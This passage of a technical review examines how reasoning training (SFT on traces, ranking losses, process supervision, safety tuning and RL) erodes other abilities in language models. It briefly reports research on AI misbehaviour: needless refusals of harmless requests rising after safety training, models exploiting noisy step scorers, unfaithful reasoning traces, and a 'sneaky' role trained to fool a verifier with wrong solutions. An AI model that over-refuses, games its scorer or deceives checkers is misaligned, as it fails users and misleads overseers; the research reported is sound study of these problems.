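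The quality of the solutions mattered more. Ren and colleagues kept the same mathematics problems but replaced the model-written solutions with short human ones, some of which skipped steps. Programming scores fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and IFEval scores from 64.2% to 52.8%, while mathematics scores didn't improve. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, programming scores fell from 29.1% to 7.9%.

**Amount of data.** In the survey by Harmon and colleagues, small trace sets did little damage, and larger sets showed no clear pattern. The size of the change to a model's weights is also a poor guide to how much it has forgotten. OpenThinker3 7B and the first OpenThinker 7B started from the same chat model, but tuning changed the weights by about 20% of their original size in OpenThinker3 and by only 1.8% in the first OpenThinker. OpenThinker3 still forgot less, 8.4% against 12.6%.

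Tuning on a small set can still end during the dip in performance, before the model recovers. Huan and colleagues found that s1.1 7B scored 10.7% on programming, down from 32.9% before tuning. Stopping early limits how much a model changes, but the model may not yet have learned to use long reasoning properly.

**Model size.** Smaller models lose more, and this is the most consistent of the four patterns. The s1.1 models are fairly easy to compare because they belong to one family and had similar training. Forgetting was 7.7% at 7 billion weights (7B), 5.3% at 14B and 3.9% at 32B. The gap was wider in programming, where the 7B model lost 22 points in the tests by Huan and colleagues and the 32B model gained 9.

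Ren and colleagues found a similar result when they trained four Qwen3 base models on the same traces. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, became slightly worse at competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. At the end of training, it was still writing about 29,000 tokens per programming problem. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. However, it improved on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

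Model size is partly a proxy for ability. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but was much weaker at mathematics before training, and training on the Countdown traces barely improved its mathematics.

The evidence is thinnest on whether reasoning traces from an unfamiliar teacher do more harm to the student model. They might, because training on another model's chat replies can damage a student's reasoning, perhaps by disrupting its style. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing Qwen3-32B's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different company. The student went through the same dip and recovery and ended with similar scores. Human solutions did far more damage, but they were of lower quality as well as different from the student's own writing, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

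## Losses from ranking or scoring the reasoning itself

Developers can compare several reasoning traces and train the model to favour the better ones, whereas SFT treats one written trace as the right one. Most experiments of this kind measure only whether reasoning improves. The few that measure damage found the largest losses when training lowered the probability of bad traces too much, and when developers added safety training to a model that could already reason.

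### Alignment Fine-Tuning

An early method shows how ranking can go wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, tuned four Llama models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For each training question, they then sampled three traces that reached the right answer and three that didn't. They scored each trace c by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens:

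s(c) = (1 / length of c) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

A model that had learned to tell good reasoning from bad should score the correct trace in each pair higher. These models did so in only 68 to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Alignment Fine-Tuning (AFT) trains the model to score traces better. The tuned model writes six traces for each question, and the researchers sort them into good and bad by the final answer alone. In the pens problem, "18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 18 + 6 = 24" would count as good. Training then adds a second term to the usual SFT loss:

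ranking loss = log[1 + Σ exp(s(bad) − s(good))]

The sum covers every pair of a good trace and a bad one, and the loss shrinks as the good traces' scores rise above the bad ones'.

This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so it can fall even when the good trace becomes less likely. Suppose a good trace scores −0.5 and a bad one −0.4, which gives a loss of 0.74. If training lowers the good trace's score to −2 and the bad one's to −3, the loss falls to 0.31, but the probability of a typical token in the good trace also falls, from about 61% to about 14%.

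Wang and colleagues therefore tried two constraints. The "detached" constraint treats s(bad) as a fixed number when calculating the weight updates, so the ranking loss can raise good traces but can't directly lower bad ones. The "boundary" constraint allows bad traces to fall a little. For each pair, it adds exp(T − s(bad)) inside the sum, where

T = 2 × s(lowest good) − 2β − s(good)

Here s(lowest good) is the score of the least probable good trace, and β is a margin, usually 0.15 in these experiments. Together they set a floor at s(lowest good) − β. Training lowers a bad trace's score when it is above the floor and raises it when it is below. If the lowest good trace scores −0.5 and β is 0.15, the floor is −0.65.

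### The collapse without a constraint

To test a finer ranking, Wang and colleagues generated eight traces for each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions and had ChatGPT rate the traces from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B, including those for two older ranking losses, RRHF and PRO. The last column is the reciprocal of the perplexity they report for correct traces.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical token probability in correct traces |
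|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20.8% | 68.7% | 63% |
| SFT + RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 56% |
| SFT + PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 43% |
| SFT + AFT, no constraint | 7.0% | 88.9% | 13% |
| SFT + AFT, boundary constraint | 26.1% | 81.4% | 73% |

(The 20.8% is low because of the small training set. The same model reached 36.5% with SFT on all the training questions.)

Without a constraint, the model got much better at ranking reasoning traces but much worse at writing them. When asked how much a girl could earn by selling muffins made of melted crayons, its answer degenerated into endless repetitions of "1.50" and "24 pieces".

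The likely reason is that the bad traces were mostly good text. They came from a model that had already learned to solve such problems, and many probably contained only one or two mistakes. For example, "18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs, and 6 + 4 = 10" differs from the correct trace in one sign and one result, but the ranking loss lowers the average probability of all its tokens, including "18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs", which the correct trace needs, and ordinary grammar and layout. Some of the lost probability goes to text that is in neither group and may be nonsense.

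The experiments with constraints support this explanation. Adding the detached constraint raised accuracy to 25.5% for RRHF and 25.8% for PRO. Milder fixes worked less well. Cutting the weight of the RRHF loss to a tenth left accuracy at 18.8%, still below SFT alone, and protecting only the lowest-rated traces in AFT gave 12.6%.

But the token probabilities in the last column of the table don't closely match the losses in accuracy. RRHF hurt accuracy about as much as unconstrained AFT did, although it lowered typical token probability only from 63% to 56%. PRO lowered the probability further, yet accuracy fell by just two points. An average over all tokens may miss damage to the few that determine whether a solution is correct.

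Direct preference optimization (DPO), now much more common than these losses, also depends on differences between scores. Wang and colleagues argue that DPO could cause the same damage, but they didn't test it.

It isn't clear that ranking is worth this risk. A simpler method, which adds the model's own correct traces to the SFT data, brought LLaMA-7B to 39.8% on GSM8K with the full training set, compared with 40.4% for AFT with the detached constraint.

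### Did AFT damage anything else?

The only test for side effects was MMLU. After training on a mixture of school mathematics, algebra and commonsense questions, LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% with SFT only, 39.3% with the detached constraint and 38.9% with the boundary constraint.

These results suggest that AFT did less harm than plain SFT, but they don't show whether it did any harm, because the table leaves out the untuned model. All three kinds of training would have helped if that model scored 36%, and hurt if it scored 42%. AFT's advantage over SFT is also uncertain, since it is less than two points and the SFT score had a standard deviation of one point across three runs. The unconstrained model has no MMLU score, so we don't know how far its collapse extended beyond mathematics.

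### Comparing single steps

Newer methods often compare steps instead of whole traces. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) builds on one such method, *Step-DPO*, in which each training example consists of an unfinished solution, a better next step and a worse one. The opening "18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs" would then be part of the prompt, so training wouldn't push its probability down directly. This should do less damage to text that is nearly good, though a bad step can also be mostly sound.

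The published results mostly show gains. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 method that contrasts good and bad reasoning traces. The method improved scores on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and ARC (school science questions). *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) reports improvement on all five of its datasets. Those scores don't measure whether a model can still follow a word limit or recall a person's birthplace.

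Some evidence suggests that preference tuning in general can weaken a model's other abilities. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested instruct models on ten sets of question-answering and commonsense problems, and found that every method it compared could cause some decline by the fifth pass through the data. With Llama-3-8B, DPO caused a larger decline than the paper's own method, even though DPO used a tenth of the learning rate. This is consistent with the small average losses CapTrack found after DPO on legal and medical data. The ten tests don't cover instruction following, refusals or other languages.

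### Process supervision and the "negative alignment tax"

Process supervision grades each step of a solution, while outcome supervision grades only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. They used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. They trained another reward model on final answers only.

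Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The process-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems and beat the outcome-trained model throughout. On 234 newer exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, the process-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model scored 63.8%.

OpenAI regards process supervision, which rewards reasoning that people approve of, as the safer method. Here it also solved more problems, a result that OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain".

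That claim has little to do with forgetting. The same generator wrote the solutions for both reward models, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't tune it with RL. Its weights didn't change, so its knowledge and ability to follow instructions couldn't have changed either. A reader also objected, in a LessWrong post with the same title as the announcement, that the experiments improved capabilities and didn't apply the method to safety. OpenAI said it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

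Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that step scores are often noisy. A model tuned against these scores could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and a test of final answers might not reveal it. Merely choosing between finished solutions doesn't carry this risk.

### Readable traces

A correct trace can still be hard for a person to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model with RL on final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways at once. Its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made more mistakes and took longer than with solutions from before the training.

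The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In a "helpful" role, the model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In a "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct, which gave the verifier harder training examples in the next round. After several rounds, the helpful solutions were as easy for people to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

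Training for correctness alone still gave higher accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 80% for it, against 60%. This "legibility tax" is a smaller gain, not a drop below the starting checkpoint's score.

Kim and Lee avoided most of it by dividing the work. They trained one Llama 2 model to solve problems, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form a small verifier could check:

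| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Correct solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. However, Kim and Lee didn't ask people to check the solutions, so we don't know how readable those solutions were. They also note that the model in the third row had no room to reason before writing its checkable solution, which may account for much of its low score.

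All the accuracy figures are for grade-school mathematics. They don't measure recall, instruction following, or whether a model that has practised writing convincing wrong solutions becomes less honest in other tasks. Testing for that loss of honesty seems especially worthwhile, because the helpful and sneaky roles in the 2024 experiment shared one set of weights.

### Faithful traces

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that RL on answers made traces 10 to 14 points less faithful to how the model reached its answer, while accuracy held steady. It proposes deleting a random step from the trace during training. This method rewards the model if the answer changes, because the step mattered, and penalizes it if the answer stays the same, because the step apparently didn't matter.

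Training with this reward might have the side effect of penalising a model's ability to recover from a missing step, since a model that can fill in the step would also keep its answer. The paper concludes that its reward preserves reasoning ability, but that doesn't establish whether the model's other abilities are preserved.

*FaithRL* (2026) checks whether the reasoning steps are valid. It reports more correct answers and fewer hallucinations, using up to 15% more compute than ordinary RL. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual questions. Both target the faithfulness of the reasoning, so a tester would still need to run the wider suite to find out how the training affected other abilities, such as multilingual answering.

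### The safety tax

SFT on mathematics traces made Qwen3-14B much more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Developers can respond by adding safety training after reasoning training. This safety training starts from the reasoning model and could weaken the reasoning it has just acquired.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this loss in s1.1-32B. They trained the model with SFT for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, had the same kind of short, fixed trace before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning about the request. "Reasoning" below is the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500.

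| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model scoring lower than it had before reasoning training, possibly because the model learned to cut its thinking short on every kind of question. If so, a little retraining might restore the ability, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. They also don't measure instruction following or factual recall.

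SafeChain did much less harm to another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose GPQA score fell by one point, or two questions out of 198. SafeChain's traces came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suggested that familiar text does less damage. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also became only slightly safer, as its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Rewording the safety data

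Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They used s1.1-7B to reword three safety datasets, then trained it on either the originals or the reworded versions.

| s1.1-7B | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
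| DirectRefusal, reworded | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 |
| STAR-1, reworded | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 |
| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 |

Rewording recovered most of the lost math performance in two of the three cases, and the models still refused harmful requests about as reliably. These results fit the earlier experiments, in which chat replies from other models disrupted the student models' reasoning.

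The knowledge column is much harder to trust. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%, and a score of 4.3% means that many responses contained no answer the grader could use. The researchers allowed only 5,000 tokens for each trace and answer together, so some responses may have run out of space. The comparison was already odd before any safety training, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B came, scored 57.4% on MMLU-Pro under the same conditions but only 19.2% on MATH500. I think the table is good evidence that rewording protects mathematical performance but very weak evidence about knowledge.

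In the same paper, ten safety examples were enough to make the model refuse. A developer who trains on a thousand may therefore be damaging the model for little extra safety.

### Smaller updates and better teachers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. LoRA's smallest form, which adds the product of two vectors to each weight matrix, was enough. Three R1-Distill models with 7 to 14 billion weights became about as safe as they did with full training. They stayed close to their original scores in mathematics, science and programming, with slight drops, such as the 14B model's in programming.

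The method worked less well when it started from an ordinary instruct model and had to preserve instruction following. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think reasoning tolerates a small disturbance better because it draws on many independent directions in the weights. Good mathematics scores after LoRA training don't guarantee that the model still follows instructions.

LoRA also doesn't make up for poor traces. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used LoRA to teach instruct models to reason about safety, with traces from reasoning models of various sizes. When the traces came from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48 to 57% of its performance on general tests (GSM8K and part of MMLU). Larger teachers did less damage. This is one of the few results here that concern an instruct model's general knowledge as well as its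 mathematics.

### Rewards for reasoning about safety

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RL with a judge model that rewarded reasoning traces that assessed whether a request was harmful, contained nothing harmful and agreed with the final answer. The training also included mathematics, programming and general questions. When the safety update conflicted with the update for those questions, the method removed the conflicting part.

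The paper says this effectively eliminates the safety tax, and average scores did hold up. The 7B model went from 65.5% to 64.8% across five tests, and the 14B model from 73.4% to 73.8%. Individual tests moved more:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | LiveCodeBench | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| 7B | MMLU | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| 14B | LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 14B | MMLU | 67.7 | 64.6 |
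| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | MMLU | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The six-point fall in programming, which looks the worst, may be noise. The scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which would have a 95% margin of error of about seven points. The 1.3-point fall for DeepSeek-R1 is more convincing if the researchers used all of the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions, because the margin would then be about half a point. The mathematical guarantee behind the method covers only the kinds of question in the training mix, and only approximately, so it doesn't ensure that the model retains obscure facts.

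The clearest harm was an increase in needless refusals. Safety training raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. The version that refused 47.7% has the same safety scores as the model in the main results, so the reassuring averages for mathematics, programming and knowledge seem to come from that version.

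## Losses from reinforcement learning on answers

Two research groups independently found that RL on answers damages a model's other abilities much less than SFT does, even when both teach the new task about equally well. They attribute this to RL training the model on its own text, so the model never has to change much. Their experiments are careful, but the models were small and the training was short. Losses have since appeared in larger and longer runs, some of which don't show up in average scores.

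### RL and SFT at equal gain

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, in separate runs. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They measured the loss of other abilities on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

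A run that learns more may also forget more, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could mislead. The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, and looked for the smallest loss on the old tests at each level of improvement on the new task. The RL models scored almost the same on the old tests however much they had improved on the new task. The SFT models' scores on the old tests fell further as they improved, and in mathematics even small improvements came with a sharp loss.

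SFT might have changed only the form of the answers, so the researchers also compared the models' internal states. They gave each model random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured whether the same paragraphs still produced similar internal states, on a scale where 1 means no change. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This suggests that SFT changed more than the form of the answers, though it doesn't prove that the model lost any facts.

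In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown arithmetic game. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on the other two tasks plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers used for SFT. The table shows losses for the two larger models in percentage points, and negative losses are slight improvements.

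| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

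Some of the SFT losses look too large to come from lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, and Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. The models may have been answering everyday requests as if they were arithmetic puzzles, a habit that a little retraining might reverse. RL on the same task left the win rates close to their starting values, at 42.0% for Llama and 34.6% for Qwen.

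A lower learning rate made SFT less harmful, but the model then improved less, even with more passes through the data.

### A problem with three answers

The pens problem from earlier shows why RL might do less damage. Suppose the starting checkpoint usually ignores the packs and multiplies 18 by 4, sometimes counts packs, and very occasionally works out the price of one pen.

| Answer | At the start | After ideal RL | After SFT on price per pen |
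|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 4 = 72 (wrong) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Count packs, 24 (right) | 39% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Price per pen, 24 (right) | 1% | 2.5% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

RL reweights answers the model already gives. It removes the wrong one and scales up the right ones, here by a factor of 2.5. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the model always right. They also prove that RL with a 0-or-1 reward produces this change under idealised conditions, which real neural networks meet only roughly.

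If the teacher always works out the price per pen, SFT trains the model to do so every time, where before it did so once in a hundred times. Both tuned models get full marks on this problem, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original model.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same conflict at the level of single tokens. SFT data contained a large cluster of tokens to which the model gave low probability while confidently predicting a different token, but text the model had written itself did not. When the researchers left those tokens out of the training loss, forgetting almost disappeared in their tests. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model of classification, that SFT can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style.

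### The two-mode picture

There is a good argument that RL should instead cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything the target does often. That should encourage the model to cover everything. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, KL(model‖target), which lets the model concentrate on one kind of answer and drop the rest.

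Chen and colleagues explored this with a simulation in which a model's possible outputs lie along a number line. The target has two humps, or modes, with a large one at −3.0 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They scored the model's coverage of each hump from 0 to 1 and trained the model until its coverage of the new hump had risen by 0.9.

A model with only one hump behaved as the argument predicts, with its coverage of the old knowledge falling by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. The researchers then gave the model two humps, one already close to the old knowledge and another at 0.5 that had to move to 3.5. This time, coverage of the old knowledge fell by 0.12 under SFT and by almost nothing under RL. SFT stretched the new hump towards the target and moved probability out of the old one to fill the gap, whereas RL shifted the new hump and left the old one in place.

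A real language model presumably has many humps, so the second version is the closer match, though this is an intuition, not a proof. RL also began to cause forgetting when the new hump had to move 4 to 6 units instead of 3, so it may offer less protection on a task that is very unlike anything the model already does.

### Which part of RL matters?

Unlike in SFT, the model in RL learns from its own attempts and from failures as well as successes, often with a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the first two differences separately on the chemistry questions. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

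Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm. It usually learned less than GRPO but did little damage, losing at most 7.7 points. Both groups concluded that on-policy data is the main cause of RL's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this conclusion, since SFT on saved successes caused more forgetting than its on-policy method did.

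Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers written by the starting checkpoint still caused a lot of forgetting. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on MMLU after this training, compared with 28.9 points after training on the 70B model's answers. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the problems, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting. SFT on text saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

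Oddly, training on the starting checkpoint's own correct answers failed. It moved the small Llama model about ten times as far as RL did, with a KL divergence of 39.3 against 4.1. In theory these answers are the ideal training data, because sampling from the checkpoint and keeping the correct answers gives exactly the 97.5% and 2.5% in the pens example. The model saw at most five answers per question and went through them twice, so it may have learned their exact wording. If so, part of the benefit of on-policy data comes from not repeating the same text, and these experiments don't separate that part from the benefit of using the model's own answers.

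### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that the loss depends on how far training has moved the model's answers to the new task, whatever the training method. They measure this distance with KL(start‖tuned), which puts the starting checkpoint first, unlike the formula in the earlier pens example. If the claim holds, a developer could estimate forgetting during training without testing old abilities.

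The best evidence that forgetting tracks KL divergence comes from a toy task. Researchers trained a small network to recognise clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could be right in many ways. Across hundreds of runs, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained only 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

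They then calculated which always-correct labels for this task required the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, which shows that SFT isn't harmful in itself and that the choice of labels matters.

In language models the R² fell to 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.52 in their own experiments, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Their figures for the smallest Llama model show how badly the measure can mislead across tasks:

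| Training | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| RL on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| RL on MMLU | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The model diverged most from its starting point in the run that caused no losses. Divergence adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so it is probably larger for tasks with long answers.

Two other small experiments also count against a simple rule that a model forgets more the further it moves from its original state. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on text the student has written. By another measure of distance, both moved the model almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but it kept 83% of its old performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compared SFT and RL on scientific questions,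 using the same 3B model as Shenfeld and colleagues. RL preserved more of the model's circuits but learned the task more slowly, and KL divergence alone didn't fully predict the forgetting. A rising divergence is a useful warning when comparing runs on one task, but it can't replace tests of other abilities.

### Larger models and other abilities

Harmon and colleagues' survey of released models found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and RL, while Huan and colleagues' Qwen3-14B experiment found much less forgetting with RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) nearly repeated that experiment. It used the same collection of mathematics problems and the same base model, added Gemma 3 12B, and ran GRPO for 200 updates.

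Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics but lowered some scores on other tests. On many of those tests, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both were trained on the same data. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data improved its programming, but not all of its other abilities.

SFT was still the riskier method. After SFT, Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse on many tasks, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond. The SFT solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably more familiar to the Qwen student. This fits the idea that SFT does more harm when the training text is unlike what the model would write itself.

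Cheng and colleagues think RL changes which strategies a model tends to use. If mathematics training favours exhaustive search, for example, the model may also try it on a scheduling problem, where it could help or replace a better approach. To check, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after, and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16. Some of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than absent, since 16 answers can easily miss a strategy the model uses 5% of the time.

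*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss on IFEval in R1-Distill-Qwen models after further RL. But those models had already been through SFT on reasoning traces, and the comparison doesn't measure any instruction-following ability they lost at that stage.

Models that read images have done worse. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL on reasoning rewards alone. It fell behind its starting checkpoint after about 100 iterations, and its performance on a perception task dropped by 7%. Several released reasoning models also did worse at perception than their starting checkpoints. MiMo-VL-7B-RL performed about as well as its starting checkpoint, possibly because its developers rewarded a wider range of abilities.

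Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained models with RL on programming, mathematics or commonsense questions and tested them on the other two subjects. Reasoning traces grew longer at first, then shrank as the model mastered the task. They report that scores on the other subjects began to fall when the traces started to shrink, and kept falling. The paper shows this only in a graph, with no SFT runs for comparison. Shorter traces may not be the cause, since longer training could explain both changes. Still, trace length is easy to monitor, and a sustained fall would be a sensible time to rerun the wider tests.

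### Temporal forgetting

A model can also lose abilities that it gained earlier in the same run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this temporal forgetting in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and counted the problems that an earlier checkpoint solved but the last one failed. After RL on 4,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B had forgotten 19.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench and 15.8% of those in MATH-500. SFT gave similar figures, 15.7% and 16.8%.

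The paper's headline range, 6.4% to 56.1%, is a share of all questions, not of the final model's errors as the abstract says. The highest figures also come from GPQA, where each question has four options. A model that guessed at random at every checkpoint would get 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the end, so it would show 65% temporal forgetting without ever having known the answers.

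On the mathematics tests, lucky guesses are rare, though a model may still switch between right and wrong answers on problems it solves about half the time. A further experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over all eight checkpoints. Spreading the samples solved over 19 percentage points more of the problems on AIME 2024 and over 13 points more of those on AMC, another competition. AIME has only 30 problems, but the two results together suggest that earlier checkpoints could solve problems that had become very hard for the last one.

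This isn't always a loss in the sense used so far. If a model learns to solve a problem by update 50 and can't solve it at update 100, it may be no worse than when it started. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the parts by tracking the success rate on each problem:

net gain = (best rate so far − starting rate) − (best rate so far − current rate)

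Each term is an average over all the problems. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the first bracket was 28.2 points and the second was 17.5, so the model kept only 10.7 points of what it had gained during training. Taking the best of several noisy checkpoints inflates both brackets by the same amount, so the error cancels in the net gain.

RL can cause such losses even though the set of training problems never changes. GRPO learns only from problems that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and this subset changes as the model improves, as do the model's answers. To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful traces from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, once in their original order and once shuffled. Although the text was identical, the original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For Llama 3.2 3B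 on programming, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

Forgetting can also stop a model from learning more during RL. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, Qwen2.5-3B largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some problems it used to solve, so it produced no correct attempts at them and got no reward to learn from. Its final score was 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when the researchers mixed its earlier successes back into the training.

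### Does RL narrow what a model can reach?

A model tuned with RL may solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given hundreds of attempts at each. In the pens example, with eight attempts per update, a method that the model uses 1% of the time turns up in only about 8% of updates, so nearly all the reward goes to the common method. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, training without a KL penalty leaves only the correct strategy that was most likely at the start. The price-per-pen method would vanish, but this would barely change the KL divergence, which would be 0.94 instead of 0.92.

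Losing the rare method does no harm on the pens problem, because counting packs works, but on a harder problem the rare method might be the only one that works.

Yue and colleagues started the debate in 2025 by comparing models' pass@k scores before and after RL at large values of k. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that RL often raised pass@1 but did not widen the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. They concluded that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ways of reasoning.

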